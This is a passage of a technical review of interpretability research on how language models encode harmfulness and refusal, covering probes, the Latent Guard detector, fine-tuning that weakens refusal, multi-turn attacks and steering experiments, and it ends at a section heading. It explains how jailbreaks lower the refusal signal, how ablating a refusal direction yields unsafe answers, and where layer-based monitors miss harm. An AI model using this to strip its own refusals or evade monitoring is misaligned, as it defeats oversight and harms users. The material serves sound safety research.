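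A reader of the researchers' LessWrong post objected that a model answering "No" to this question has not refused, because refusing would mean declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may work at this shallow level, by eliciting refusal words. They added that without the instruction to choose between two words, steering sometimes makes the model decline and sometimes makes it answer something like "No".

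The separation also helps explain jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts generally lowered the refusal signal, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that some attacks suppress the harmfulness signal and others suppress both signals. They also found a harmfulness signal in the activations while the model was writing a harmful answer, even when the signal had been missing at the end of the request.

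Chua and colleagues also found that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B are fairly similar in the middle layers but diverge in the late ones, so a single cosine, such as the value of 0.1, describes only the layer where it was measured.

### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the clusters into a detector called Latent Guard. It flags a request if the activation at the request's last token is closer to the harmful cluster than to the harmless one. The model computes this activation anyway, so the detector needs no second model. The researchers compared it with Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier with eight billion parameters, on successful jailbreaks and on both kinds of exception. For the model Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3.

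A detector built on clusters may sound like evidence for regions, but with two centres the rule is linear. If c₁ is the harmful centre and c₀ the harmless one, then

‖h − c₁‖² < ‖h − c₀‖² exactly when 2(c₁ − c₀)·h > ‖c₁‖² − ‖c₀‖²

When the squared distances from h to the two class means are compared, the squared length of h cancels, leaving a linear probe whose weights are the difference in means. Comparing cosines also gives a flat boundary. Latent Guard's accuracy is therefore evidence about a direction with a threshold, not about whether either class fills a bounded region.

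Latent Guard also kept working after Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model (trained the finished model further) on harmful requests with compliant answers. The model then complied, but the harmfulness signal at the request hardly changed.

### What happens when fine-tuning weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even if the data are harmless. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuses a request for instructions on robbing a bank. After training on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, the model starts to list steps, but after the same amount of training on school mathematics problems instead, it still refuses.

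Refusal may be weaker because the model's activations no longer separate harmful requests from harmless ones, or the activations may separate them as before while the model refuses less. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, then applied the probes unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions of these models. Most of the versions were made with LoRA, which trains only small matrices added to the model's weights, and 18 were made by training all the weights.

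All five training sets were benign. Three contained general instructions or coding requests, one mathematics problems, and one medical exam questions. Two other language models judged whether each answer to a harmful request complied with it. Cao and colleagues counted refusal as weakened if compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

AUROC was close to 1 nearly everywhere, so it could not show gradual changes. The researchers therefore also measured how far apart the two classes' scores were, relative to their spread:

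d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

retention = d′ in the fine-tuned model / d′ in the original model

Suppose a probe's scores in the original model average 0 on harmless requests and 10 on harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1. Then d′ is 10. After fine-tuning, the harmful average falls to 5.2, the harmless average stays at 0, and the standard deviation rises to 1.3. This gives a d′ of 5.2/1.3 = 4, so retention is 4/10 = 0.4.

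If the scores are normally distributed, AUROC is still about 0.998, because nearly every harmful request scores higher than nearly every harmless one. But a monitor with its threshold at 5, halfway between the original averages, would now miss about 44% of the harmful requests, a problem that shows up in retention but not in AUROC.

Cao and colleagues' results differ sharply between the two positions:

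| Result across the fine-tuned models | Request's last token | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AUROC | 0.9987 | 0.981 |
| Median retention where refusal weakened | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Median retention where refusal held | 1.01 | 0.87 |
| Harmful requests missed at the original threshold, where refusal weakened | At most 3% | 39% (median) |
| Correlation between retention and the rise in harmful compliance | 0.16 | −0.87 |

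At the request's last token, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in every version. One version, based on Ministral-8B, complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests, yet the old probe still separated them from the harmless ones. Where refusal weakened, the activations moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the original harmful and harmless means, but this hardly affected the separation along the probe's direction.

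At the template's last token, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side while harmless requests stayed in place. In each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less separation between the two than every version whose refusal had held. This ordering does not hold across models. Versions of Qwen3-32B with weakened refusal retained 0.57 to 0.76 of the separation, more than the 0.42 to 0.50 retained by five versions of Gemma-3-12B whose compliance had risen by at most 8 points.

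### Which harmful requests get through

The same pattern appears among the requests to a single model. Cao and colleagues rescaled the probe's scores so that 0 was the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 its average for harmful ones. Where refusal had weakened, the harmful requests that models complied with had a median score of 0.39 at the template's last token, and those they still refused had a median of 0.62. At the request's last token, the harmful requests that models complied with still scored 0.95.

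Most of these requests had not been borderline from the start. The original model's score at the template's last token predicted poorly which requests would get through, with an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.68. The score after fine-tuning predicted this better, with an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.96.

A low score at the template's last token makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. For example, after Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on Alpaca, the score for a request about tools for scraping email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model complied. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria at home fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, with a warning instead of its usual refusal sentence. For a request about stealing personal information, the score barely changed (0.97 to 0.99), and the model refused.

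The drift also starts early. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template's last token had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps. By then, harmful compliance had risen 9 of its eventual 22 points.

### Checking the probe and the data

A frozen probe could fail because the information is gone or because it has moved to another direction. Cao and colleagues therefore trained new linear probes on each fine-tuned model and tried a frozen nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer. As further controls, they matched harmful and harmless requests by word count and trained a probe on a label unrelated to harm, whether a request was longer than the median for its class. The table gives the median retention for each check.

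| Check | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal held | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refitted linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Requests matched by length | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

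Refitting the probe recovers about half of the loss at the template's last token, so part of the information had moved to other directions. The length probe shows that fine-tuning disturbs this token in general, but the harmfulness probe follows refusal much more closely. In all eight models, the harmfulness probe ranked every version with weakened refusal below every version with intact refusal, while the length probe did so in only two.

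A more serious problem is that the harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca and a similar collection, so a probe could partly learn to recognise the source. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even before fine-tuning. The contrast between the positions remained, with a median retention of 0.84 at the request and 0.46 at the template where refusal had weakened.

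Cao and colleagues' new requests include harmless prompts that look harmful, which chat models often refuse. In the original models, the probe at the template's last token flagged 47–83% of these prompts, while the probe at the request's last token flagged only 1–6%. This fits Zhao and colleagues' account, in which the template's last token encodes the model's tendency to refuse. The request probe was also much less sensitive, flagging only 27–51% of the new harmful requests, compared with 97–99% for the template probe.

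Llorente-Saguer studied the same question in models whose refusal direction other developers had removed from the weights. He read harmfulness from the whole request, not only its last token, and found that removing refusal changed the AUROC for detecting harmful requests by at most 0.003 in four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Harmfulness was also readable in the base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants.

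A harmfulness direction fitted on the base model does not always work on the trained assistant. It lost at most 0.010 in AUROC in three of the four model families, but in Gemma-3, assistant training rotated the direction by 73°. At a threshold with 1% false alarms, the base model's direction caught 17.5% of harmful prompts in the assistant, while a refitted direction caught 75.1%. Information about harm can therefore survive training even if a probe fitted before training stops working. The stability that Cao and colleagues found may be specific to light, benign fine-tuning.

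### Harm spread over several messages

Some attacks build a harmful request gradually over a conversation, and each message may look innocent on its own. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three such automated attacks on three chat models with seven to nine billion parameters. They computed harmfulness directions at the last token of the user's message and tested them at early, middle and late stages of the conversation.

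Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate as they went on. Separation was best when the model had the full conversation, and generally worse when it had only the latest message or the whole conversation merged into one message. The boundaries between turns therefore seem to matter as well as the words. Weak separation early on may be appropriate, since an opening message may contain nothing harmful. It may also partly reflect the method, because the most successful direction came from final messages and matched early messages less well.

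The three attacks produced different directions, with low to moderate cosines between them. Each direction generally worked best on the attack it came from. This could mean harmfulness has several directions in longer conversations. But each direction is a difference in means between attack conversations and ordinary dialogues, so it also includes the style of the attack.

Husieva and Alvarez also found that the harmfulness directions were only weakly aligned with a direction that separates successful attacks from failed ones. This fits the distinction between harmfulness and refusal, although the attack-success direction is only a stand-in for refusal. The study includes no interventions, so it can't show why the attacks succeed.

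### How the signal grows across layers

Most of these studies summarise a request by its activation at one layer, or by an average over several. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, instead followed the prompt's last token through every layer. At layer l they computed the cosine between the activation hₗ and a harm direction vₗ:

pₗ = (hₗ·vₗ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖)

They obtained vₗ from the difference in means, adjusted for how much activations vary within each class.

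In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the cosine between the activations for harmful prompts and the harm direction was near zero up to about layer 8. It then rose steadily through the middle layers and reached about 0.4 or more in the late ones. A cosine of 0.4 means that 16% of the activation's squared length lies along the harm direction. For harmless prompts, the cosine stayed near zero or fluctuated. Three other model families showed the same pattern.

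Mohammad and Bayazıt fitted a separate direction at every layer, so the rise shows that each layer's best direction becomes more prominent with depth. It does not show that a quantity builds up along one fixed axis. They also report cosines above 0.97 between harm directions fitted to different random samples of the data at the same layer. These cosines show that the fitting is stable, but they do not show whether the direction changes from one layer to the next.

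The researchers also built a detector called HERALD, which uses seven features of the curve, such as its final value, its smoothness and the layer where it first exceeds a threshold. On F1, a 100-point accuracy measure, HERALD averaged 2.3 to 4.1 points higher than earlier activation-based detectors across eight test sets. For jailbreaks, the signal crossed the threshold at about layer 7 and rose fairly consistently, but for social stereotypes it crossed at about layer 19 and rose less regularly. A monitor that reads one early layer could therefore detect some kinds of harm and miss others.

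### Information that is present but unused

A probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Suppose the first of an activation's two entries is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, but every later layer uses only the second. A probe on the first entry would have an AUROC of 1, but changing that entry wouldn't affect the model's answer.

Cao and colleagues therefore conclude only that harmfulness remains decodable, meaning that a linear probe can still read it. They do not claim that the model uses it at either position. For comparison, their length probe could tell long requests from short ones at the template's last token in the original models, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.94, but that is no reason to think that length decides whether a model refuses.

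Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments provide stronger evidence that the model uses the harmfulness direction, because changing the activation along it changed the model's answers. They do not show how much the model relies on this direction for ordinary requests, without steering. Cao and colleagues' results show that an intact harmfulness signal at the request is not enough to produce refusal. It is still unclear whether the drift at the template's last token causes the weaker refusal or only accompanies it.

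The distinction between harmfulness and refusal matters more for repairing a model than for monitoring it. A monitor can use information that doesn't affect the model's response. But if a fine-tuned model still has an intact harmfulness signal that no longer leads to refusal, strengthening that signal would do little.

### Why a line can separate the classes whatever their shape

Cao and colleagues tested their probes on requests the probes had not seen, so the near-perfect separation is not just the result of fitting a flat boundary to a few points in thousands of dimensions, but it still does not show that harmfulness is a single direction.

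Suppose there are 14 kinds of harm, each with its own coordinate. Harmless requests are near 0 on all 14 coordinates, and a harmful request is near 1 on the coordinate for its kind and near 0 on the others. The safe region is then a polytope with 14 faces, where every coordinate is below 0.5. A linear probe can also separate harmful from harmless requests, because the coordinates sum to about 1 for harmful requests and about 0 for harmless ones. With independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.05 on each coordinate, the sum has an AUROC of about 0.9999 on new requests of the same kinds.

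With four times as much noise, the sum's AUROC drops to about 0.83 because it adds up the noise from all 14 coordinates, while the largest single coordinate still gives an AUROC above 0.99. The region's advantage appears only when the task is hard enough for the linear probe to make mistakes. Cao and colleagues' linear probes scored near 1 on their main test, so a nonlinear probe could do almost no better.

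A hierarchy can pass the same test. The earlier tree of harms passed it once every kind of harm shared one vector. The probe detects that shared vector but gives no information about the branches.

In a stricter test, Llorente-Saguer removed the harmfulness direction from the activations and fitted a new one to what was left. The average AUROC across four chat models fell to 0.598, and in two of them it was close to chance. This looks like strong evidence that a single direction carries the signal.

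However, the eight points on a plane from the first section would give the same result, although no line separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones. The difference between the two groups' means points along (1, 1), and removing it leaves only the score x − y. The weapons requests score 5, the fraud requests score −5, and the harmless requests score between −2 and 2. This score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because the weapons requests rank above every harmless request and the fraud requests rank below. But a rule with two boundaries, which labels a request harmful if it scores above 3 or below −3, still separates the two groups perfectly.

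## Harm categories: one axis, a subspace or a tree

To test whether fraud, violence and self-harm share a direction, researchers fit one direction per category and compare them, because a single probe that detects every kind of harm can't show this. If the directions are nearly parallel, harm has one axis. If they differ but fit within a few dimensions, harm occupies a subspace. A tree also requires a particular relation between general harm and its special cases.

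### Fifty-five probes and one dominant direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, compared 55 narrow kinds of harm, such as employment scams and data theft. These are the subcategories of CatQA, a collection of harmful questions with 11 categories and five subcategories in each. For every subcategory, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish 10 harmful CatQA prompts from 10 harmless Alpaca instructions. The probes used the output of the attention step, at every token, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They averaged about 0.90 accuracy on test data.

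Each probe has a weight vector, so this gave 55 vectors per layer. Shah and colleagues stacked them into a matrix and applied singular value decomposition, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much of the vectors' total squared length, or energy, lies along each. That amount is the square of the direction's singular value σ. The effective rank K is the smallest number of directions that together reach a chosen share τ of the energy:

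(σ₁² + … + σ_K²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ τ

For example, singular values of 10, 2 and 1 have squares of 100, 4 and 1. The first direction has 100/105 of the energy, or 95.2%, so the effective rank is 1 at τ = 0.95 but 2 at τ = 0.99.

In Llama, the effective rank at τ = 0.95 was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. If the 55 vectors had equal lengths and equal angles between them, a rank of 1 would mean that every pair was at most about 18° apart. Qwen2-7B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, but reached rank 1 only at lower values of τ. The categories may still differ in consistent ways, because the calculation includes the component that all the vectors share, and a large shared component can hide real differences in the remaining 5%.

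Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left. Mean accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87. The new probes were linear too, so the result is evidence of further linear directions, although Shah and colleagues suggest that each subcategory may have a nonlinear representation.

Llorente-Saguer's refitted probes did much worse than these, but the two studies removed different directions. Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means, which gives the harmful and harmless training examples the same average. Removing a trained probe's weight direction usually leaves part of that difference in place. For example, if the class means differ by (3, 4) and a probe uses only the first entry, removing its direction leaves the means 4 apart, and a new probe can use that difference.

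### What the harmless prompts contribute

All 55 probes used the same 10 harmless prompts, and a shared comparison set can make unrelated categories look alike. The effect is easiest to calculate for differences in means. Suppose the average activations for weapons, fraud and harmless requests are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so that no two have anything in common. Subtracting the harmless average gives

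weapons: (1, 0, −1)  fraud: (0, 1, −1)

The cosine between these directions is 0.5, an angle of 60°, and all of the similarity comes from the harmless average.

With 55 unrelated categories of this kind, the leading direction would have 51% of the energy. It would reach 95% only if the harmless average were more than four times as far from the centre of the harmful prompts as each category's average is. So a shared comparison set does not guarantee Shah and colleagues' result, but a large overall difference between CatQA questions and Alpaca instructions would produce it. The two sets differ in harmfulness, but also in topic and phrasing. Trained probes don't follow this arithmetic exactly, but the same problem can affect them.

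The probes seem to have detected other differences besides harmfulness, judging by the words that activated them most strongly. Shah and colleagues ranked words from 300 text passages for several categories and layers. The top ten for weapons at layer 16 and for data theft at layer 19 share nine words, including "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", and differ only in "terrorism" and "hardware".

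In an exploratory LessWrong report, Maruyama and Pace tracked how the directions for seven BeaverTails categories developed across 39 training checkpoints (saved copies) of Olmo 3 7B, from random weights to the finished chat model. Each direction was the difference between the average for 1,000 prompts in that category and the average for a fixed set of Alpaca prompts.

The directions never merged into one. Violence, financial crime, non-violent crime, and drugs and weapons formed a fairly tight group, while privacy violation stayed furthest away. Privacy and hate speech moved somewhat closer to general harm when the developers fine-tuned the model on example answers.

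The same broad pattern appeared at step 0, before the network had learned anything, so at that stage it could only reflect the wording of the prompts. The probes also had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more near the start of training. When Maruyama and Pace had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different vocabulary, this early AUROC dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. Training changed the pattern, mostly in the first 100,000 steps. However, similarities between category directions are evidence of a learned concept only if they exceed those in an untrained network.

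### What remains after removing general harm

A better comparison gives each category its own harmless prompts. Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, paired every harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic. In one pair, the harmful request asks for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation, and the harmless one asks for the same plan for heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories and another 100 drawn from all of them.

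At the request's last token, the difference in means over a category's pairs gives that category's vector, v_c. The mixed pairs give a vector for general harm, v_g. The category residual is what remains of v_c after removing the part along v_g:

r_c = v_c − (v_c · v̂_g) v̂_g

Here v̂_g is v_g rescaled to length 1. If v_g = (2, 0) and v_c = (2, 1), the residual is (0, 1).

If the residuals held only topic information, adding one to a harmless request should not make the request look harmful. Park, Jeong and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with a version of Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion task, where the answer "Certainly" marks a request as harmful. The effect depended on the category:

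| Effect on harmless requests | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest increase in "Certainly" | Hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller increase | Child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
| Weak or near the baseline | Malware; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

The order of the 11 categories was very similar across the three models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was 0.97 between Gemma and Llama, 0.92 between Gemma and Qwen, and 0.89 between Llama and Qwen. A second set of 100 harmless prompts gave consistent results. Random error in fitting the vectors would be unlikely to produce such similar orders in three models, so some categories seem to contain a harm signal beyond the general one.

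The residuals could also make models refuse harmless requests, but this effect was less consistent across models, with rank correlations of 0.59 to 0.80. In Qwen, the hate residual raised "Certainly" answers by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of requests. The residual for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1% of requests. The gap between judging a request harmful and refusing it therefore also appears within individual categories.

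These experiments do not show how large the category-specific part is in ordinary processing. The researchers rescaled every residual to a fixed fraction of the length of v_g before adding it, so within each model, tiny and large residuals ended up the same length. The fraction was 0.25 for Gemma and Llama but 0.6 for Qwen, because 0.25 had little effect in Qwen.

Park, Jeong and colleagues also found that adding a residual at one layer usually made the activations at later layers more aligned with general harm, and by more than adding random perpendicular directions did. This is possible because each layer can copy information from one direction to another. For example, suppose general harm is (1, 0) and the added residual is (0, 1). If a later layer adds half of the second entry to the first, the residual becomes (0.5, 1), which has a cosine of 0.45 with general harm. Two directions can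 therefore be perpendicular at one layer even though the model uses one to compute the other.

### When an angle shows a real difference

Categories of refusal show a similar mix of shared and separate structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) fitted a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others covered requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or harmless but dangerous-looking. Each direction was the difference between the model's mean activations on 32 prompts of one kind and on 32 benign prompts, measured just before the model's answer.

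Most cosines between the directions in Gemma-2-9B were between 0.4 and 0.6. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions are distinct but overlap substantially. However, 10 of the 11 directions were computed with the same pool of benign prompts, which alone would give unrelated categories a cosine of 0.5 if the averages were equally long. The typical cosine is therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal signal.

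The differences between pairs are more informative, because refusals on safety and policy grounds formed one cluster and refusals due to missing information or abilities formed another. This grouping makes sense, but all the prompts for missing information and abilities came from one benchmark, CoCoNot, whose style may have contributed to the clustering.

Sparse autoencoders provide better evidence of a shared core. For each of 11 kinds of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on benign prompts the model had answered. A small set of features ranked highly for all 11, and many others ranked highly for only one or a few. The benign prompts alone can't create this overlap, because a feature can rank highly for a category only if it is often active on that category's prompts. Some of the shared features responded to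 harmful requests or illicit content, while specialised ones responded to harassment, for example, or to requests for unsupported types of media.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, tried to rule out the effect of shared neutral prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, they fitted one direction for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as requests for its hidden instructions. Both used the same neutral questions for comparison, and the directions were about 75° apart. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate the two refused categories without neutral prompts, and it did so perfectly in cross-validation. Harmful requests scored 81.2 on average, questions about the model −78.4, and neutral questions 2.9.

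Khindkar and Povarova take this as ruling out an artefact of the neutral prompts. It does show that the two categories differ, but the three unrelated averages in the earlier calculation give the same pattern. On the line from fraud to weapons, the fraud average scores −1, the weapons average 1 and the harmless average 0. The test therefore can't show how much the neutral prompts affected the 75° angle. Each category also had only 10 prompts for fitting, in a space of 3,584 dimensions, so many other directions would have separated the two categories equally well.

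An angle between two directions is easier to interpret alongside the angle expected by chance. *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for two kinds of dangerous instruction to household robots. Textual risk is visible in the wording, as in "ignite the curtain". Recognizing physical risk requires knowing what the action would cause, as in "microwave an egg". The data contained 113 tasks with textual risk, 187 with physical risk and 300 safe tasks. The table gives the angle between the two risk directions in four sizes of Qwen2.5.

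| Model size (parameters) | Angle between probes | Angle between differences in means |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 75.9° | 49.1° |
| 7 billion | 74.2° | 54.6° |
| 14 billion | 71.6° | 63.2° |
| 32 billion | 71.9° | 67.7° |

Wang and colleagues then split the 300 unsafe tasks at random into groups of 113 and 187 and trained a probe on each group. These probes were 60.4° apart on average. The probes for the real categories, textual and physical risk, were 76.3° apart, more than in any random split. The difference between the two kinds of risk therefore adds about 16° to an angle that is mostly due to the fitting method. The researchers ran this control only on the 3-billion-parameter model.

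The extra direction also improved detection only slightly. In the same model, a threshold on the textual direction misclassified 163 of the 600 tasks, a threshold on the physical direction misclassified 159, and a boundary that used both misclassified 148. Wording may also explain part of the angle between the two directions, because a classifier based only on word frequencies was 79.8% accurate on these tasks.

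To exclude such cues, Wang and colleagues built a second dataset in which the danger depends on the combination of an object and the place where the robot puts it. Word frequencies now gave an AUROC of 0.497, no better than guessing, but a probe reached 0.718 on combinations missing from its training data, so the model seems to represent physical danger to some extent. The dataset covers only physical danger, so it can't show whether textual risk has a different direction.

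Comparisons between categories also need to use the same layer and the same way of reading activations. Llorente-Saguer's two readings of the same harmful prompts gave directions 73° apart, about the same as the angle between textual and physical risk. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) reports a comparable change with depth in four models. Self-harm directions from neighbouring layers were similar, with average cosines of 0.76 to 0.92. Between the first and last thirds of the network, the average cosines were 0.14 to 0.38, or angles of about 68° to 82°.

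### The four-point test for a tree

Angles between directions can't show whether a set of concepts forms a tree. One test that can be applied to any set of distances takes four points and divides them into two pairs, which is possible in three ways. For each way, it adds the distances within the two pairs. Hyperbolicity, written δ, is half the gap between the largest sum and the second-largest:

δ = (largest sum − second-largest sum) / 2

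In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal, so δ is 0. The table shows the test for four nodes of the harm tree from the theory section, where distance is the number of edges between two nodes, and for the corners of a square with sides of length 1.

| | Harm tree | Square |
|---|---|---|
| First pairing | harm-fraud + weapons-abuse = 1 + 2 = 3 | two opposite sides = 2 |
| Second pairing | harm-weapons + fraud-abuse = 2 + 3 = 5 | the other two sides = 2 |
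| Third pairing | harm-abuse + fraud-weapons = 2 + 3 = 5 | two diagonals = 2.83 |
| δ | 0 | 0.41 |

To compare sets of different sizes, researchers divide δ by the largest distance between any two points. For the square this gives 0.41/1.41, or 0.29.

A score of 0 can occur without a meaningful hierarchy. Four perpendicular vectors of equal length are all the same distance apart, so the three sums are equal and δ is 0. They fit a tree, but only one in which every point connects directly to a single centre. Unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are often close to this arrangement.

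*A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to ten models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts covered mathematics, programming, common sense and truthfulness, but not harm. For each prompt and layer, the researchers sampled 2,000 sets of four tokens and measured the ordinary distances between their activations.

The layer mattered more than model size. Middle layers were the least tree-like, with median scores of about 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B. Scores fell to between 0.55 and 0.68 in that model's final layers. Training on code also lowered the final-layer median on programming prompts, from 0.676 in the base model to 0.438 in the code-trained version.

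These numbers are useful only for comparing layers and models, because they don't match the published formula. With ordinary distances, no four points can score higher than the square's 0.29. *Hyperbolic Genome Embeddings* (2025) describes a scale, used in some studies, that runs from 0 for a perfect tree to 1. Doubling the formula's result would give a similar range, but the square would then score 0.59, far below 0.995.

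The atlas also measures tree structure among the tokens of a single prompt rather than among categories of harm, so a low score could reflect nested code or grammar. Testing whether fraud and violence are branches of harm would require points that represent categories, such as averages over many prompts.

### From clusters to parents and children

Joad and colleagues found clusters of similar categories with an algorithm that repeatedly merges the most similar groups. The algorithm produces a branching diagram from any set of directions, including random ones, so the diagram alone does not establish a hierarchy. In a hierarchy, the model must also represent the parent category, connect each child category to the correct parent, and treat a change of child differently from a change of parent.

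*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* includes tests of this kind for places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. The researchers held out whole branches, for example by fitting on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on those in Asia and Africa. Across four models, their method picked the correct parent with an average accuracy of 0.74 to 0.84. When they shuffled the parents among the test items, accuracy fell below 0.02.

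They also used steering to change an item's parent in the hierarchy. To move Paris from France to Germany, they subtracted the direction for "part of France" from the activation for "Paris" and added the one for "part of Germany". In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits made the new parent more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. Changing only the immediate parent sometimes changed the model's predictions about higher levels to match. But in Qwen3 14B, steering worked in only 12% of cases for organisms, even though an organism's parent could be read with an accuracy of 0.80. A model can therefore contain a hierarchy without relying much on the directions it can be read from.

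Models can also represent a tree that is new to them and described only in the prompt. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) described small trees to models and asked for the path between two nodes. They then looked for a projection B, onto at most five dimensions, for which the distance ‖Bx − By‖ matches the number of edges between two nodes with activations x and y. A separate linear probe estimated each node's depth.

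Both probes worked on held-out examples, and they worked better when the model had found the right path. Removing the directions they used substantially lowered the model's accuracy. The distance probe transferred from trees with one or two levels below the root to trees with three or four, but the depth probe transferred only weakly. The signal was weaker in the steps of school mathematics solutions, where the tree is implicit. The best correlations in a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model were 0.29 for distance and 0.49 for depth.

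The evidence on harm is much thinner. Shah and colleagues grouped their 55 probe vectors by similarity and compared the groups with CatQA's 11 parent categories. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a chance match, averaged 0.0003 across layers and never exceeded 0.072. This is only weak evidence against a hierarchy, because the vectors were nearly parallel and each came from 10 harmful prompts, so small fitting errors could have determined the groups.

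CatQA's category tree may also be the wrong one to look for in model representations. It lists weapons under illegal activity but weapon making under physical harm, and it puts scams under both economic harm and fraud. A model that represented these subcategories by similarity would not reproduce CatQA's grouping.

The category residuals can test the theory that parent and child vectors are perpendicular, without depending on the grouping. If the theory is right, the part specific to a category should change the kind of harm but not its overall level. The residuals for fraud and malware roughly fit this prediction, since they hardly affected whether harmless requests looked harmful, but the residuals for hate and adult content do not. However, the theory defines right angles with a different inner product from the ordinary one that Park, Jeong and colleagues used, so part of the general harm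 signal may have remained in those residuals.

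## Steering experiments: how many directions control refusal

Steering experiments can show whether a model uses a direction, which the angles between directions cannot show. Most of these experiments measure refusal, because it is easy to tell whether a model has refused.

### One direction that turns refusal on and off

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they chose one direction, computed as the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions. When they added this direction to the activations for 100 harmless instructions, the models refused requests that they normally answer. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When they ablated the direction on 100 harmful instructions, the models refused far less often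 and produced unsafe answers.

In a small example, the average activation is (1, 3) for harmless requests and (4, 7) for harmful ones. The difference in means is r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

| Intervention | Part along r̂ | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add r to the harmless average | 3 | (1, 3) + (3, 4) | (4, 7) |
| Ablate r̂ from the harmful average | 8 | (4, 7) − 8 × (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
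| Ablate r̂ from the harmless average | 3 | (1, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Addition turns the harmless average into the harmful one. Ablation sets the component along r̂ to zero for every request, so it moves both averages to the same point instead of turning the harmful average into the harmless one. This leaves no difference between the averages for later layers to use. That point is outside the normal range, since even the harmless average had a value of 3 along r̂, so researchers need to check that ablation doesn't damage the model in other ways. Arditi and colleagues found little change on most standard benchmarks, but TruthfulQA scores consistently fell, perhaps because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to what models refuse.

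Adding a direction and ablating it are both necessary experiments because a direction can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a model refuses if either x or y is above 1. Adding (4, 0) to a harmless request at (0, 0) makes the model refuse, but ablating the x direction doesn't stop it from refusing a harmful request at (0, 4). If the model instead refuses only when both x and y are above 1, ablating x stops it from refusing a harmful request at (4, 4), but adding (4, 0) to the harmless request doesn't make it refuse. Arditi and colleagues found directions that passed both tests, so they described each direction as necessary and sufficient for refusal.

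They also found some evidence that the direction matters even when no one is steering the model. Adding a certain string of nonsense text to harmful requests stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing them. The string also lowered the activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high. However, they tested only one such string on one model.

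Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof because they had not searched for the best direction. They also noted that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal.

### Cones of directions that all work

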